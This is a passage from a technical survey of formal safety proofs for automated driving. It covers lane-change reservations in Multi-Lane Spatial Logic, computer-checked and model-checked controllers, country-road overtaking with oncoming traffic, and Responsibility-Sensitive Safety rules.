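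Jeannin's group also automated turning the condition "safe at every position" into a formula. In *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners*, Kheterpal, Tang and Jeannin (2022) observe that the edge of the danger zone follows the paths of two opposite corners, except where the pair changes, and their program builds the formula from those paths. In *Automatic Certification of the Active Corner Method for Collision Avoidance*, Kheterpal, Slagel and colleagues (2026) extended the program to produce a proof for each rectangle and path, which the theorem prover PVS checks in 8 to 65 seconds. Writing the proofs exposed cases where the formula missed a collision unless the program applied a precaution originally meant only for paths made of several pieces. The method does not yet reproduce the 2020 result for cars, because its rectangle slides along the path without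 rotating.

The 2026 paper handles a moving obstacle by tracking one aircraft's position relative to another, which turns the second aircraft into a fixed point. This works because both flight paths are known in advance, whereas a lead car's driver can brake at any time. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) gives a dL proof that covers obstacles that move while the robot steers and accelerates. But as Abhishek and colleagues point out, it measures only the distance between centres, which would keep a long car much farther from its neighbours than lanes allow.

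Timing is missing too. *Envelopes and Waves* (2022), a study of several vehicles turning at once, remarks that dL work on skidding cars deals mainly with the geometry of paths. Geometry is enough for one stationary obstacle, since it doesn't matter when the car passes. With traffic in the next lane, the same swerve can be safe or cause a collision depending on when it begins. At 100 km/h, the car above clears the obstacle with a gap of 17.6 metres. If another car is coming up behind at 130 km/h in the lane it swerves into, the rule for entering a lane requires 98.7 metres between them, but the swerving theorem doesn't require the ego car to check for that car.

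## Changing lanes on a motorway by reserving road space

The swerving theorems describe one car's path in detail and leave out the traffic around it. *An Abstract Model for Proving Safety of Multi-Lane Traffic Manoeuvres* (Hilscher, Linker and colleagues, 2011) instead covers a motorway with any number of cars, using no steering angles, braking rates or differential equations in its proof. Each car reserves the stretch of road it needs, and the paper proves that no two cars' reservations ever overlap.

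### Proofs that allowed gentle collisions

The idea of giving road space to a car changing lanes is older. In the 1990s, the California PATH project (Partners for Advanced Transit and Highways) designed automated highways on which cars would travel in *platoons*, closely spaced convoys that follow a leader. In *Driving Safely in Smart Cars*, Puri and Varaiya (1995) looked for a way to prove such a design safe. They called a highway unsafe if two vehicles could collide at a relative speed above a chosen limit. This allows a platoon to bump gently into the one ahead when joining it, but any collision at other times counts as a failure.

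To check a controller, they allowed the vehicle ahead any acceleration between full braking and full throttle, and searched for the behaviour that brings the two vehicles closest. For one controller with braking of 5 metres per second squared, the closest approach found was 1.4 metres. The search is numerical and, as they acknowledge, only approximates the true worst case, so this example is not a proof.

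For lane changes, Puri and Varaiya introduced an "abstract vehicle", which fills both lanes from the moment the car signals until it has finished. Cars behind it in either lane keep their distance, as in the highway model of Loos and colleagues. If two cars signal for the same gap at the same moment, another mechanism has to decide between them, which Puri and Varaiya did not specify.

Lygeros, Godbole and Sastry (1997), in *A Design Framework for Hierarchical, Hybrid Control*, treated the other vehicles as the opponent in a two-player game. The controller wins if its car stays safe whatever the others do, and where it cannot win, the vehicles have to coordinate. According to Hilscher and colleagues, the group's later theorem about several lanes was proved only in outline and did not cover two cars heading for the same lane.

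### Claims, reservations and views

In the 2011 model, all traffic runs in one direction on numbered lanes. Each car has a position, a speed and an acceleration, and it *reserves* the lane it is driving in, or both lanes while it moves from one to the other. It can also *claim* one neighbouring lane, which corresponds to indicating a move into that lane. In every lane it reserves or claims, the car takes up its *safety envelope*, which is its length plus its braking distance. A claim may overlap with other cars' claims and reservations, but two cars' reservations must never overlap.

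The traffic can change in six ways. Time passes, or a car changes its acceleration, claims a lane, withdraws a claim, turns a claim into a reservation, or gives up one of two reserved lanes.

Reserving the whole braking distance is cautious. A car at 100 km/h that can count on braking at 4 metres per second squared reserves 96.5 metres in front of its bumper, and no other car's reservation may begin there. Under the rule for entering a lane, the same car could follow a car travelling at 80 km/h with a gap of 55.3 metres, because the car ahead also needs some distance to stop. The reservation rule leaves out that distance, as if the car ahead could stop instantly. The advantage is that a follower doesn't need to know how hard the car ahead can brake.

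No car can sense the whole motorway, so the model gives each car a *view*, made up of some neighbouring lanes and a stretch of road around the car. The standard view extends in each direction by the distance the fastest car with the weakest brakes needs to stop. For a top speed of 130 km/h and a braking deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, that is 163 metres.

A car's sensors determine what it perceives within its view. Linker and Hilscher (2015), in *Proof Theory of a Multi-Lane Spatial Logic*, give an example of a view covering positions 12 to 42. Another car at position 3.5 has a safety envelope 11.5 long, so only the part from 12 to 15 lies in the view, and that part is braking distance. Sensors that detect only the bodies of other cars would miss this car.

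### A logic that cuts up the road

Multi-Lane Spatial Logic (MLSL) is a language for describing what a view contains. Its basic formulas, re(c), cl(c) and free, each describe a stretch of one lane. The formula re(c) holds if car c's reservation fills the whole stretch, cl(c) holds if c's claim fills it, and free holds if no car reserves or claims any part of it.

Two *chop* operators put these pieces together. The horizontal chop φ ⌢ ψ holds if one can cut the view across the road so that φ holds for the rear part and ψ for the front part. The vertical chop cuts the view between two lanes, and one writes it by placing one formula above the other. An example from the 2011 paper, slightly expanded, describes the view of a car E:

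```
free ⌢ re(E) ⌢ free ⌢ cl(A) ⌢ free
re(C) ⌢ free ⌢ re(A) ⌢ free
```

From the back of the view to the front, the upper lane has free road, car E's reservation, free road, a stretch claimed by car A, and free road. The lower lane has car C's reservation, free road, car A's reservation, and free road. So car A is ahead of C in the lower lane and is preparing to move into the upper lane in front of E.

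Putting angle brackets around a formula means that it holds somewhere in the view, whatever surrounds it. (This has nothing to do with the diamond operator of dL.) The safety condition is then, for all pairs of different cars c and d,

¬⟨re(c) ∧ re(d)⟩,

or in words, nowhere is there a stretch of lane that both cars have reserved. The condition contains no distances. Hilscher and colleagues had originally included a way to measure lengths, and found to their own surprise that neither their controllers nor their proofs used it.

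### Changing lanes when every braking distance is known

The first controller relies on each car being able to perceive the full safety envelope of every car in its view. It is a *timed automaton*, a diagram of states and transitions with a clock, and it takes the ego car through four states.

| State | Condition while the car is in it | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | the car reserves one lane, and no other reservation overlaps with its own | the car claims a neighbouring lane |
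| Checking | the car holds its claim | if another car's claim or reservation overlaps with the claim, the car withdraws it; otherwise it goes on |
| Ready | nothing overlaps with the claim, for at most a fixed time | if an overlap appears, the car withdraws its claim; otherwise it reserves the new lane |
| Changing | the car reserves both lanes, for at most the time a lane change takes | the car gives up the old lane |

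The checking state handles the case that Puri and Varaiya left open, in which the ego car in lane 0 and another car in lane 2 both try to move into the same gap in lane 1. Both can safely claim the gap at the same time, but neither can reserve it while the other's claim stands, so at least one has to withdraw first.

### Why no two reservations overlap

The theorem holds if no reservations overlap at the start, every car has a distance controller that keeps reservations from overlapping while time passes and accelerations change, and every car uses the lane-change controller above.

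The proof is by induction on the number of changes since the start. The inductive step begins at any moment when no reservations overlap and checks each of the six possible changes. When time passes or a car changes its acceleration, the distance controller is assumed to prevent an overlap. Claiming a lane, withdrawing a claim and giving up a reserved lane add nothing to any car's reservation. Only the sixth change, turning a claim into a reservation, could create an overlap.

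The controller lets the ego car turn its claim into a reservation only from the ready state, where no other car's claim or reservation overlaps the ego car's claim. By the induction hypothesis, no other reservation overlaps the ego car's existing reservation either. After the change, the ego car reserves exactly the space it had reserved or claimed before, which Hilscher and colleagues call the *reservation lemma*. So the enlarged reservation doesn't overlap any other.

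The proof compares an arbitrary ego car with one other arbitrary car at a time, so the result holds for any number of cars. Unlike the proof by Loos and colleagues, this proof doesn't need to work along a queue from each car to the next, because reservations must be disjoint for every pair of cars, whatever order they drive in.

In the model, changes happen one after another, so two cars can't create reservations at the same instant. Linker points out in *Spatial Reasoning about Motorway Traffic Safety with Isabelle/HOL* that, under this assumption, checking a claim only against other cars' reservations would be enough. Checking it against other claims as well keeps the cars safe even if they act simultaneously.

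### When a car sees only the bodies of other cars

Real sensors can measure where another car is, but not how far it needs to stop. The second controller therefore assumes that each car knows its own braking distance but only the physical size of the others. This is enough for cars ahead, because a safety envelope begins at the rear of its car, which the ego car can detect. The danger comes from cars behind in the new lane. A car approaching at 130 km/h that can brake at 4 metres per second squared reserves 163 metres in front of it. If it is 60 metres behind the ego car's claim, the ego car detects 60 metres of empty road, although the claim lies well inside the other car's reservation.

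So the ego car asks for help by radio. It claims the new lane, checks for overlaps it can see, and broadcasts a request. A car c can help if it satisfies

⟨re(c) ⌢ free ⌢ cl(ego)⟩,

meaning that somewhere in one lane there is car c's reservation, then free road, then the ego car's claim. The ego car can evaluate this formula only with c's body in place of its reservation. Car c evaluates the same arrangement with its own braking distance included, so its answer is reliable. It agrees to help if there is free road beyond its braking distance and it is not changing lanes itself. The car 60 metres back would not agree. Until the manoeuvre ends, the helper refuses requests from other cars that want to enter between the two.

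If no car answers within a fixed time, the ego car looks for cars behind its claim in the new lane. If it sees one, it withdraws the claim. Otherwise, it may reserve the lane. This last step needs a fourth assumption, that a car can see at least as far as the longest possible safety envelope, so any car too far away to see is also too far away to need the space.

The induction changes only where a car creates a reservation. If a helper has agreed, the proof uses the helper's view, in which the claim and the helper's full reservation don't overlap. The reservation lemma then applies as before.

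### Proof rules and a computer-checked proof

Hilscher and colleagues proved all of this by hand. Linker and Hilscher extended the logic with lengths and statements about future changes, and gave it proof rules that they proved sound. They used these rules to derive the reservation lemma formally.

They also proved that the extended logic is *undecidable*, even without the statements about change. This means no computer program can take an arbitrary formula and always determine whether some traffic situation makes it true. Their proof uses two-counter machines, simple computers that store only two whole numbers but can carry out any computation given enough steps. A formula about cars can encode the run of such a machine, so a program that could decide all formulas could also decide whether any such machine ever stops, which is impossible. This rules out a fully automatic prover for the logic,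 but people can still prove particular theorems, and dL has the same limitation. A car can also still use formulas as checks, since testing one formula against the car's current situation is much easier.

In 2017, Linker rebuilt the model in the proof assistant Isabelle and checked the safety theorem there. The proof script is about 200 lines long and follows the same induction. It covers infinitely many cars and any fixed number of lanes, but it states the controllers' duties as formulas and does not include the automaton itself. A March 2025 version of the proofs, in Linker's *Hybrid Multi-Lane Spatial Logic* (2017), is available for a recent Isabelle release.

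Linker then changed the sensors so that cars detected only each other's bodies. Isabelle still accepted the safety theorem, but the theorem now established only that each situation looked safe to one car, not that the cars were safe. Linker constructed a situation in which a car e is halfway through a lane change and a car c is coming up behind it. No reservations overlap from e's view, but from c's view, c's braking distance reaches into e's reservation.

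Linker repaired it by requiring that every car be safe according to its own view, and that a car create a reservation only if neither its own view nor any other car's view shows a conflict. The proof then succeeds. The distance controller still needs only one car's view, but the lane-change controller now needs information from other cars, which confirms that the radio messages in the 2011 controller served a purpose.

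### Safe cars that never change lanes

Linker also concedes that the theorem holds even for cars that don't drive. It rules out overlapping reservations but does not guarantee that any car ever completes a lane change.

In *Introducing Liveness into Multi-lane Spatial Logic lane change controllers using UPPAAL*, Schwammberger (2018) found that the first controller can fail in this way. UPPAAL is a model checker, a program that explores every reachable state of a system of timed automata. Her test case had four lanes and three cars, all travelling at the same constant speed, so their relative positions never changed. Cars A and B were almost level, with lane 1 free between them, and car E was far enough away to change lanes at any time. UPPAAL confirmed in under four seconds that no collision could occur.

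It also produced a run in which no car ever changes lanes. A and B both claim lane 1, notice the overlap, withdraw, and repeat this forever. These steps take no time in the model, so the clock never advances and even E, which has no competitor, never changes lanes. Hilscher and colleagues had taken care that no controller could block the passage of time, but they missed this loop. Schwammberger removed it by making a car wait for a set time between claiming a lane and deciding what to do. UPPAAL then verified that at least one car always changes lanes eventually.

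A and B could still keep getting in each other's way. In a second repair, a car that has withdrawn its claim waits a variable time, between one and four time units, before trying again. With both repairs, UPPAAL verified that each car eventually changes lanes. Schwammberger notes that the result is still not fair, since one car may get its turn far more often than the other.

The safety theorem covers any number of cars, but progress has been checked for only four. Up to 16 lanes caused no difficulty. Adding a fourth car, however, raised the checking time for the last property from 2.7 to 1,025 seconds, and with a fifth car UPPAAL had not finished after a day.

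Members of the group have since extended the model to country roads with oncoming traffic and worked on deriving such controllers automatically. *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications* (Tulcan, Bohrer and colleagues, 2026) uses MLSL's idea of naming places on the road, but replaces the continuous road with a grid in which each car occupies one cell. Formulas can refer to the cell in front, behind, to the left or to the right, and to the next moment or all later ones. A safety formula requires that the ego car's cell never contains the other car.

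Tulcan and colleagues' programs search for sequences of moves that satisfy a formula, and the main obstacle is the number of candidates. Two cars on a grid of 15 cells can be arranged in 225 ways if collisions are allowed, so there are about 130 trillion possible histories of six moments. Limiting each car to three possible moves at each step leaves about 13 million. The fastest of the three programs applies restrictions like this one while it builds the histories. In the tests, which included an overtaking manoeuvre, the simplest program exceeded the ten-minute limit on larger cases that the fastest could still handle. The method is intended for offline work such as generating test cases. It searches a fixed grid over a limited time, so its results don't extend to arbitrary numbers of cars or arbitrarily long trips.

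### What the distance controller has to do

The safety theorem assumes a distance controller that keeps reservations apart. It therefore doesn't model stopping distances, engine power or the behaviour of the car ahead, which are arguably the hard part of the problem. Linker (2015), in *Proofs for Traffic Safety*, divides the proof into two layers. The upper layer deals with road space. The lower layer deals with motion, and must keep to the upper layer's constraints and supply correct information about how much space each car needs.

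In 2015, Olderog, Ravn and Wisniewski answered the objection by building that lower layer in *Linking Spatial and Dynamic Models for Traffic Maneuvers*. They replaced each formula in the first controller with a check that sensors can carry out.

| Condition in the logic | Check with sensors |
|---|---|
| No reservation overlaps with the ego car's | the gap to the car ahead exceeds the ego car's braking distance |
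| No reservation ahead overlaps with the claim | the same, for the car ahead in the new lane |
| No reservation behind overlaps with the claim | the gap to the car behind in the new lane exceeds the longest braking distance of any car |
| No other claim overlaps with the claim | no car on the far side of the new lane is signalling to enter it |

The check in the first row covers only the road ahead. This is enough if every car uses it, because the rear car of any two in a lane checks for the one in front. Olderog and colleagues proved that the sensor checks never permit a step that the original controller forbids, so the safety theorem still holds when cars use them.

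The controller in the third row needs no helper because it assumes the worst case. If some cars travel at 130 km/h and can be relied on to brake at only 4 metres per second squared, the ego car needs 163 metres behind it, whichever car is actually there. By contrast, the rule of Loos and colleagues requires no gap when the ego car is travelling at 100 km/h and the car behind it at 80. The worst-case controller is safe, but it would rarely change lanes in moderately dense traffic.

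For the distance controller, Olderog and colleagues used a car model with air resistance and limited engine and brake torque. Their controller either accelerates or brakes fully, depending on the gap and the speeds of the two cars. They state that the ego car never hits the car ahead, whatever speeds that car drives at, if the initial gap is at least the braking distance at the speed limit.

The argument on paper wrongly assumes that the controller accelerates only when the gap is at least that long. The control rule also allows acceleration at a shorter gap while the car ahead is faster. Suppose the ego car has stopped just behind a stationary car, which then pulls away only slightly faster than the ego car can follow. If the controller reacts weakly to the size of the gap, the ego car can reach 70 km/h while only a few metres behind. If the car ahead then stops dead, as the model allows,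 the cars collide. This problem disappears if the ego car can brake harder than the car ahead ever does and the controller's settings take that difference into account, but Olderog and colleagues impose these conditions only for a later part of their result.

The lane change also assumes that the gaps to the cars ahead in both lanes exceed the ego car's maximum braking distance plus the distance it covers while changing lanes. For a car with a top speed of 100 km/h, braking of 6 metres per second squared and a lane change that takes 3.5 seconds, this comes to 64.3 + 97.2 = 161.5 metres. The steering plan assumes constant speed. The front wheels turn one way until the car reaches a calculated heading, then the other way until it is straight again. This determines how long the lane-change controller must allow, but Olderog and colleagues add that a real car would also need to correct its path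 as it goes. They don't prove that the car stays within the two lanes it has reserved.

The sensor checks are meant for an automated car driving among ordinary ones, since requiring every car to be automated and to communicate would be impractical. But the theorem applies only if every other car runs the same controller or has a driver who follows the same protocol by hand, so it does not cover a driver who changes lanes without signalling.

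## Overtaking against oncoming traffic on a country road

The motorway proofs let the ego car stay in the passing lane indefinitely, but on a two-way road it has to return before an oncoming car arrives. *Proving Safety of Traffic Manoeuvres on Country Roads* (Hilscher, Linker and Olderog, 2013) proves the whole manoeuvre safe, from pulling out to moving back, with any number of other cars in both directions. As on the motorway, "safe" means that no two cars' reservations overlap.

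### What a two-way road adds

A border b now divides the numbered lanes. Cars in lanes up to b normally drive towards increasing positions, and cars in higher lanes towards decreasing ones. A car may drive against the normal direction only in the two lanes next to the border, b and b + 1, and only to overtake. An ordinary country road has only these two lanes.

Each car is permanently assigned one of the two driving directions, and its safety envelope extends from its rear in that direction. If two cars have their rears at position 900 and envelopes 54.5 metres long, the envelope of the car driving forwards covers the road from 900 to 954.5, and that of the oncoming car covers 845.5 to 900.

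The motorway formulas contained no distances, but a car must check that the free road ahead is long enough before it pulls out into oncoming traffic. Hilscher and colleagues therefore added length measurement to MLSL. Below, free[x] means a free stretch exactly x metres long.

The cars also need to exchange messages, even though the model assumes perfect knowledge, meaning that each car perceives every safety envelope in its view. A gap may be free when the ego car pulls out, but a car from the next lane may move into it before the ego car returns. Another car could also enter the lane that the ego car is using to pass.

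### How much free road the ego car needs

Four distances enter the calculation. The ego car covers d_out while it moves out, d_pass while it passes and d_back while it moves back. The fourth, d_max, is the furthest that any car can travel in the time that a whole overtaking manoeuvre may take. Two sums then matter:

k1 = d_out + d_pass

k2 = k1 + d_back + d_max.

The distance k2 therefore covers the ego car's entire path in the oncoming lane plus the path of the fastest possible oncoming car. Before pulling out, the ego car must find a lead car c for which two formulas hold somewhere in its view:

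```
cl(ego) ⌢ free[k2]
re(ego) ⌢ (free ⌢ re(c) ⌢ free)[k1] ⌢ free[d_back]
```

The first formula requires k2 metres to be free in the oncoming lane in front of the ego car's claim. The second allows only the lead car in the next k1 metres of the ego car's own lane and requires a further d_back metres to be free.

In a rough example, Hilscher and colleagues consider a car at 100 km/h overtaking one at 80 km/h. They put the braking distances at 50 and 40 metres, and estimate that passing takes about 17 seconds and 500 metres. They do not show the calculation, but one can reconstruct it. The ego car must start with its front bumper at least 50 metres behind the lead car and finish with its rear 40 metres in front. If both cars are 4.5 metres long, the ego car has to gain 99 metres. At a speed difference of 5.6 metres per second, this takes 17.8 seconds, during which the ego car covers 495 metres.

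The lane changes add to the time and distance, because the ego car reserves both lanes during each of them and must stay clear of the lead car lengthways. If each takes 3.6 seconds, or 100 metres at this speed, the whole manoeuvre takes 25 seconds and 695 metres. If oncoming cars also drive at no more than 100 km/h, k2 is 1,390 metres. The ego car's own envelope also lies in front of it, so the car must see 1,444 metres ahead. Hilscher and colleagues arrive at 1.5 kilometres by doubling their 500 metres and adding another 500 for lane changes and braking.

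The result depends heavily on the speed difference. In the table, the 99 metres stay fixed and both the ego car and the oncoming car drive at 100 km/h.

| Lead car's speed | Duration of manoeuvre | Ego car covers | Free road needed (k2) | Must see ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 km/h | 42.8 s | 1,190 m | 2,380 m | 2.43 km |
| 80 km/h | 25.0 s | 695 m | 1,390 m | 1.44 km |
| 70 km/h | 19.1 s | 530 m | 1,060 m | 1.11 km |
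| 60 km/h | 16.1 s | 448 m | 895 m | 0.95 km |

The distance needed to overtake also depends on how hard cars can brake. Hilscher and colleagues call 50 metres an overestimate of the braking distance at 100 km/h, but stopping in that distance requires a deceleration of 7.7 metres per second squared, more than the tyres deliver at the friction coefficient of 0.7 used in the swerving study. If cars can be relied on to brake at only 4 metres per second squared, the ego car has to gain 167 metres to pass the car doing 80 km/h, and must see 2.17 kilometres ahead.

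The test for the ego car's own lane measures the road as it is when the ego car pulls out, so it guarantees a place to return to even if the next car beyond the lead car stops instantly. In the example, that car must be about 670 metres ahead of the lead car, whereas 115 metres would be enough if it could be relied on to hold 80 km/h. A car running this protocol would therefore hardly ever overtake in a queue.

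### Three controllers and a helper

The controller for moving out is the motorway lane-change controller with two additions. The ego car also withdraws its claim if either formula fails, and it broadcasts an "attention" message with its identity as it turns the claim into a reservation. From then on, the lead car has to keep its speed constant.

Hilscher and colleagues describe the passing controller only in words because it is so simple. The ego car accelerates, holds the higher speed until it has passed the lead car, and refuses any other car's request to enter the road ahead of it.

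To move back, the ego car claims its old lane, reserves it immediately and gives up the oncoming lane once the change is complete. This third controller performs no checks because the second formula already guarantees that there is enough space.

The helper controller runs in the lead car, the one being overtaken. Every car in range receives the ego car's attention message, and each checks whether the ego car's reservation is behind its own in the same lane with only free road between them. If so, it is the lead car, and it refuses every request to move into the gap ahead of it until it sees the ego car's reservation there.

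For these refusals to work, a car in any other lane must broadcast a request before it changes lanes, wait for a fixed time, and move only if it receives no refusal. A road with one lane in each direction has no other lanes for a car to come from, so the refusals protect the ego car only on wider roads. The model omits side roads and driveways, from which a car could turn into the gap on any country road.

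### Why the free road is long enough

The proof tracks the free road ahead of the ego car through the three phases. Let d_change be the furthest an oncoming car can travel during one lane change. Overtaking takes two lane changes, which leaves the oncoming car at most d_max − 2·d_change to travel during the pass.

| Phase | Ego car covers | Oncoming car covers at most | Free road left | In the example |
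|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before pulling out | – | – | d_out + d_pass + d_back + d_max | 1,390 m |
| Moving out | d_out | d_change | d_pass + d_back + d_max − d_change | 1,190 m |
| Passing | d_pass | d_max − 2·d_change | d_back + d_change | 200 m |
| Moving back | d_back | d_change | 0 | 0 m |

The oncoming car's three shares add up to exactly d_max, so in the worst case the two reservations touch at the instant the ego car gives up the oncoming lane, but they never overlap. The bumpers are still 100 metres apart then, because a reservation includes the braking distance.

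This part of the argument assumes only that the oncoming driver stays in lane and within the speed limit, so it would hold even for a human who does not know the protocol.

However, the sums include no spare distance. The ego car's envelope grows when it accelerates to pass, from 40 to 50 metres in the example if it was following at 80 km/h. The proof does not account for this growth, so the calculation of d_pass has to include it.

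### Two cars that overtake towards each other

An oncoming car D may also want to overtake. If D is less than k2 away, the ego car cannot pull out, because D is driving in the lane the ego car needs. The dangerous case is therefore when the two cars are too far apart to see each other, both pull out, and then need the same stretch of road to return to their own lanes.

Hilscher and colleagues rule this out with an assumption about how far each car can see. Each car travels at most d_max during its manoeuvre, so two cars' paths can overlap only if the cars start less than 2·d_max plus one safety envelope apart. The theorem assumes that every car sees exactly that far, 1,444 metres in the example, so two cars whose paths could overlap would have seen each other.

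That argument compares the positions of both cars at one moment, so it works for two cars that pull out together but not for an oncoming car that pulls out when the ego car has nearly finished overtaking. Suppose the ego car has just passed the lead car and is about to move back. The oncoming car, D, checks the lane it would borrow, finds 1,390 free metres up to the lead car's reservation, and pulls out. But the ego car is ahead of the lead car, and its reservation reaches 54.5 metres further towards D. The ego car now moves back without checking. Over the next 25 seconds, the gap between the ego car and D closes by 1,390 metres, so their reservations overlap by 54.5 metres just before D is back in its own lane. D avoids a collision by 0.8 seconds, but the overlap contradicts the theorem. To repair the protocol, D could treat any overtaking car in its view as if it had already returned to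 its lane.

The proof is a sketch on paper, and Hilscher and colleagues leave mechanical support for such proofs to future research. Their definitions contain at least one slip that a proof assistant would expose. As printed, a stretch of lane counts as free only if no car in any lane is level with it, so the lead car would always block the oncoming lane and no car could ever overtake.

### Seeing a kilometre and a half

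The theorem assumes perfect knowledge, but today's sensors are far from perfect. *You Shall Not Pass* (Bauske and Fleig, 2025) gives ranges of up to 200 metres for radar and lidar (distance measurement by laser) and 250 metres for cameras, while overtaking on a country road can require up to 900 metres. Bauske and Fleig knew of no commercial system that helps drivers overtake on such roads, although cars that overtake automatically on motorways were already on sale. Bends, hills and trees, which the model leaves out, shorten the view further.

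Bauske and Fleig's own system leaves the search for oncoming cars to the driver. It uses a three-dimensional map to calculate how far the driver can see, assumes a car is coming, and warns the driver if the visible stretch of road is too short.

Radio could replace sight if oncoming cars announced themselves. The protocol already depends on radio, and its conference slides assume instantaneous broadcast. Lost messages would be dangerous because a car that asks to change lane treats no reply as permission. If the lead car's refusal is lost, the other car moves into the gap that the ego car needs. The same can happen if the attention message is lost, because the lead car then never starts refusing. By contrast, under the motorway controller for cars with limited sensors, a car that received no answer withdrew its claim if it saw another car behind.

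Zaher, Solovey and Cohen (2026), in *Bringing Network Coding into Multi-Robot Systems*, simulated an ego car overtaking a truck that hides an oncoming car. The ego car gives up overtaking if it receives 25 messages from the oncoming car while it can still brake and move in behind the truck. With a standard method that resends lost messages, enough messages arrived in time in about 60 per cent of 1,000 runs. A method that sends extra, combined messages in advance, so that the receiver can reconstruct lost ones, raised this to about 80 per cent. Both figures depend on the assumed loss rates and the requirement of 25 messages, so they are not failure rates for the 2013 protocol, which needs only a few messages. They do show that delivery by a deadline is far from certain over a poor connection.

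In 2013 the group said it would next lift the assumption of perfect knowledge, as it had for motorways, but it seems never to have published this for country roads. Schwammberger's *Imperfect Knowledge in Autonomous Urban Traffic Manoeuvres* (2017) gives cars that know only their own braking distance a way to turn safely at junctions by asking every car at or near the junction for help. It leaves the safety proof to future work. Linker's computer-checked proofs are for one-way traffic, and so is the link to engines and brakes that Olderog and colleagues built. *Space for Traffic Manoeuvres*, Olderog's 2017 overview, still cites the 2013 paper for country roads.

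### No way back

The ego car can abandon the overtake only while it holds a claim. Once it has reserved the oncoming lane, the controllers only let it finish passing the lead car. The theorem does not cover cases where the lead car speeds up, an unequipped car pulls out of a side road, or the ego car's engine delivers less than expected. In these cases, a human driver would brake and fall back behind the lead car.

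Adding that option would require a new arrow in the diagram and a way to keep the gap behind the lead car open. The ego car gives up its old lane as soon as it has moved out, and the car behind may then close that gap within seconds. The helper protects only the gap in front of the lead car. The ego car would therefore have to keep its reservation in the old lane or ask the car behind to leave room, and the proof would need a further distance calculation for the retreat.

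Being able to retreat would let the ego car overtake with a much shorter view of the road. It would need to see enough free road for the rest of the manoeuvre when it commits itself, rather than enough for the whole manoeuvre before it starts. Bauske and Fleig place the point of commitment where the centres of the two cars are level. In the example above, the ego car would still have 322 metres to cover from there, so it would need 645 metres of free road instead of 1,390, provided that it could retreat safely at every moment before.

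Their own formula requires even less distance, because it replaces braking distances with a gap of one second to the overtaken car and a margin of 1.5 seconds to the oncoming one. For the same two cars at constant speed and an oncoming car doing 124 km/h on a road with a 100 km/h limit, it gives 393 metres, which is still more than a camera can cover.

Several planners can abandon an overtaking manoeuvre, but the three described here have no safety proof. Palatti and colleagues tested theirs in simulation and assumed a detection range of 20 metres, a distance that two cars approaching each other, each travelling at 100 km/h, cover in 0.4 seconds. In *Learning Based High-Level Decision Making for Abortable Overtaking in Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), Malayjerdi, Alcan and colleagues trained a neural network to decide whether and when to abort. It reduced collisions in simulation, and they also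 tried it on an automated shuttle. The planner in *Unifying Decision Making and Trajectory Planning in Automated Driving* (2026) timed a pass around two oncoming cars in a test on a suburban road, refining its path as its predictions became more certain.

The closest thing to a safety proof that covers abandoning the overtake comes from control theory. In *Safe-by-Construction Autonomous Vehicle Overtaking using Control Barrier Functions and Model Predictive Control* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2023), the ego car computes two plans at every step, one that ends in front of the lead car and one that ends behind it. The car switches to the second plan as soon as the first has no solution. A pen-and-paper proof shows that at least one plan always exists if both exist at the start and the lead car either only accelerates or only brakes during the manoeuvre.

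In the simulations, the ego car never touched another vehicle. When the lead car accelerated at 1 to 3 metres per second squared, the ego car completed 29 of 30 passes. At 3 to 5 it completed 11, and at 5 to 7 it abandoned every pass. In a scenario where the oncoming car was too fast for any pass to succeed, a conventional planner with no option to retreat failed to stay safe in all 30 runs.

Yuan and colleagues also relax their assumptions about the oncoming car. Their main analysis assumes that it is automated and will brake too, so it accepts any gap in which both cars could stop without colliding. If a human is driving the oncoming car, the ego car instead assumes at every step that the oncoming car accelerates as hard as it can up to the speed limit, and turns back if that would cause a collision. This applies the worst-case reasoning behind d_max throughout the manoeuvre.

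The guarantee has limits. The proof that one of the two plans always exists assumes that only running out of time can rule a plan out, so it does not cover an oncoming car that blocks both. Yuan and colleagues explain the rules for human drivers but do not prove a theorem about them. Their scenario has only three vehicles, so no other car can close the gap behind the lead car, and no theorem prover has checked the argument. They also show that the condition on the lead car is necessary. If the lead driver copies every change in the ego car's speed, no controller can make the ego car pass or fall back, and it stays in the oncoming lane.

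## Passing or yielding to reach the hard shoulder, with rules derived in a program logic

Most of the proofs so far rule out collisions without showing that the ego car gets where it needs to go, which matters when it has to leave the road. An automated car whose driver has stopped watching may need to pull over before it can hand back control. It then has to stop at a given place on the hard shoulder, even if other cars occupy the lane in between. It can accelerate and pull in ahead of them, or brake and let them pass. *Goal-Aware RSS for Complex Scenarios via Program Logic* (2022), by Ichiro Hasuo and fourteen co-authors, gives a method for deriving rules that guarantee that the car arrives without a collision. The method extends Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the distance rules that Strauss and Mitsch partly formalised.

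### A condition and a response

RSS comes from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, argue that mileage alone can't establish safety. Showing that an automated car causes at most one death in a billion hours, a thousandth of the human rate, would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and any change to the software would require driving those miles again. They also reject absolute safety as a goal, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't avoid a collision if the cars on every side close in on it. RSS instead sets rules for each road user, and its central theorem is that no collisions occur if everyone follows them.

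*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) defines an RSS rule as a condition paired with a *proper response*. The car can check the condition from present positions and speeds. The proper response is a control strategy that keeps the car safe starting from any state in which the condition holds. For a car following another, the condition is the earlier safe-distance condition for unequal brakes, and the response is to brake at a rate of at least b after a reaction time of at most ρ seconds. The car may drive freely until the condition is about to fail.

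Whoever proposes a rule has to prove that its response never leads to a collision if it starts while the condition holds. The proof may assume that other road users follow five principles:

1. Do not hit the car in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Give right of way rather than take it.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

In exchange, the response must respect these principles, so that proofs about other cars can rely on it. Hasuo concedes that this is argued only informally, because the principles are informal. The safety claim therefore consists of a theorem that assumes the other cars comply, together with the claim that they do, which cannot be proved.

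The fifth principle covers some cases in which another driver fails to respond. The ego car must then brake or swerve out of danger, provided that this doesn't break its obligations towards anyone else. It plans the escape assuming the other car will keep its present acceleration.

### Who must react to a cut-in

RSS also has a sideways distance. It assumes that two neighbouring cars may accelerate towards each other at a rate a_s for ρ seconds, and that each then brakes its sideways motion at a rate b_s. A car drifting towards the other at speed u covers

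D(u) = uρ + a_s·ρ²/2 + (u + a_s·ρ)²/(2b_s)
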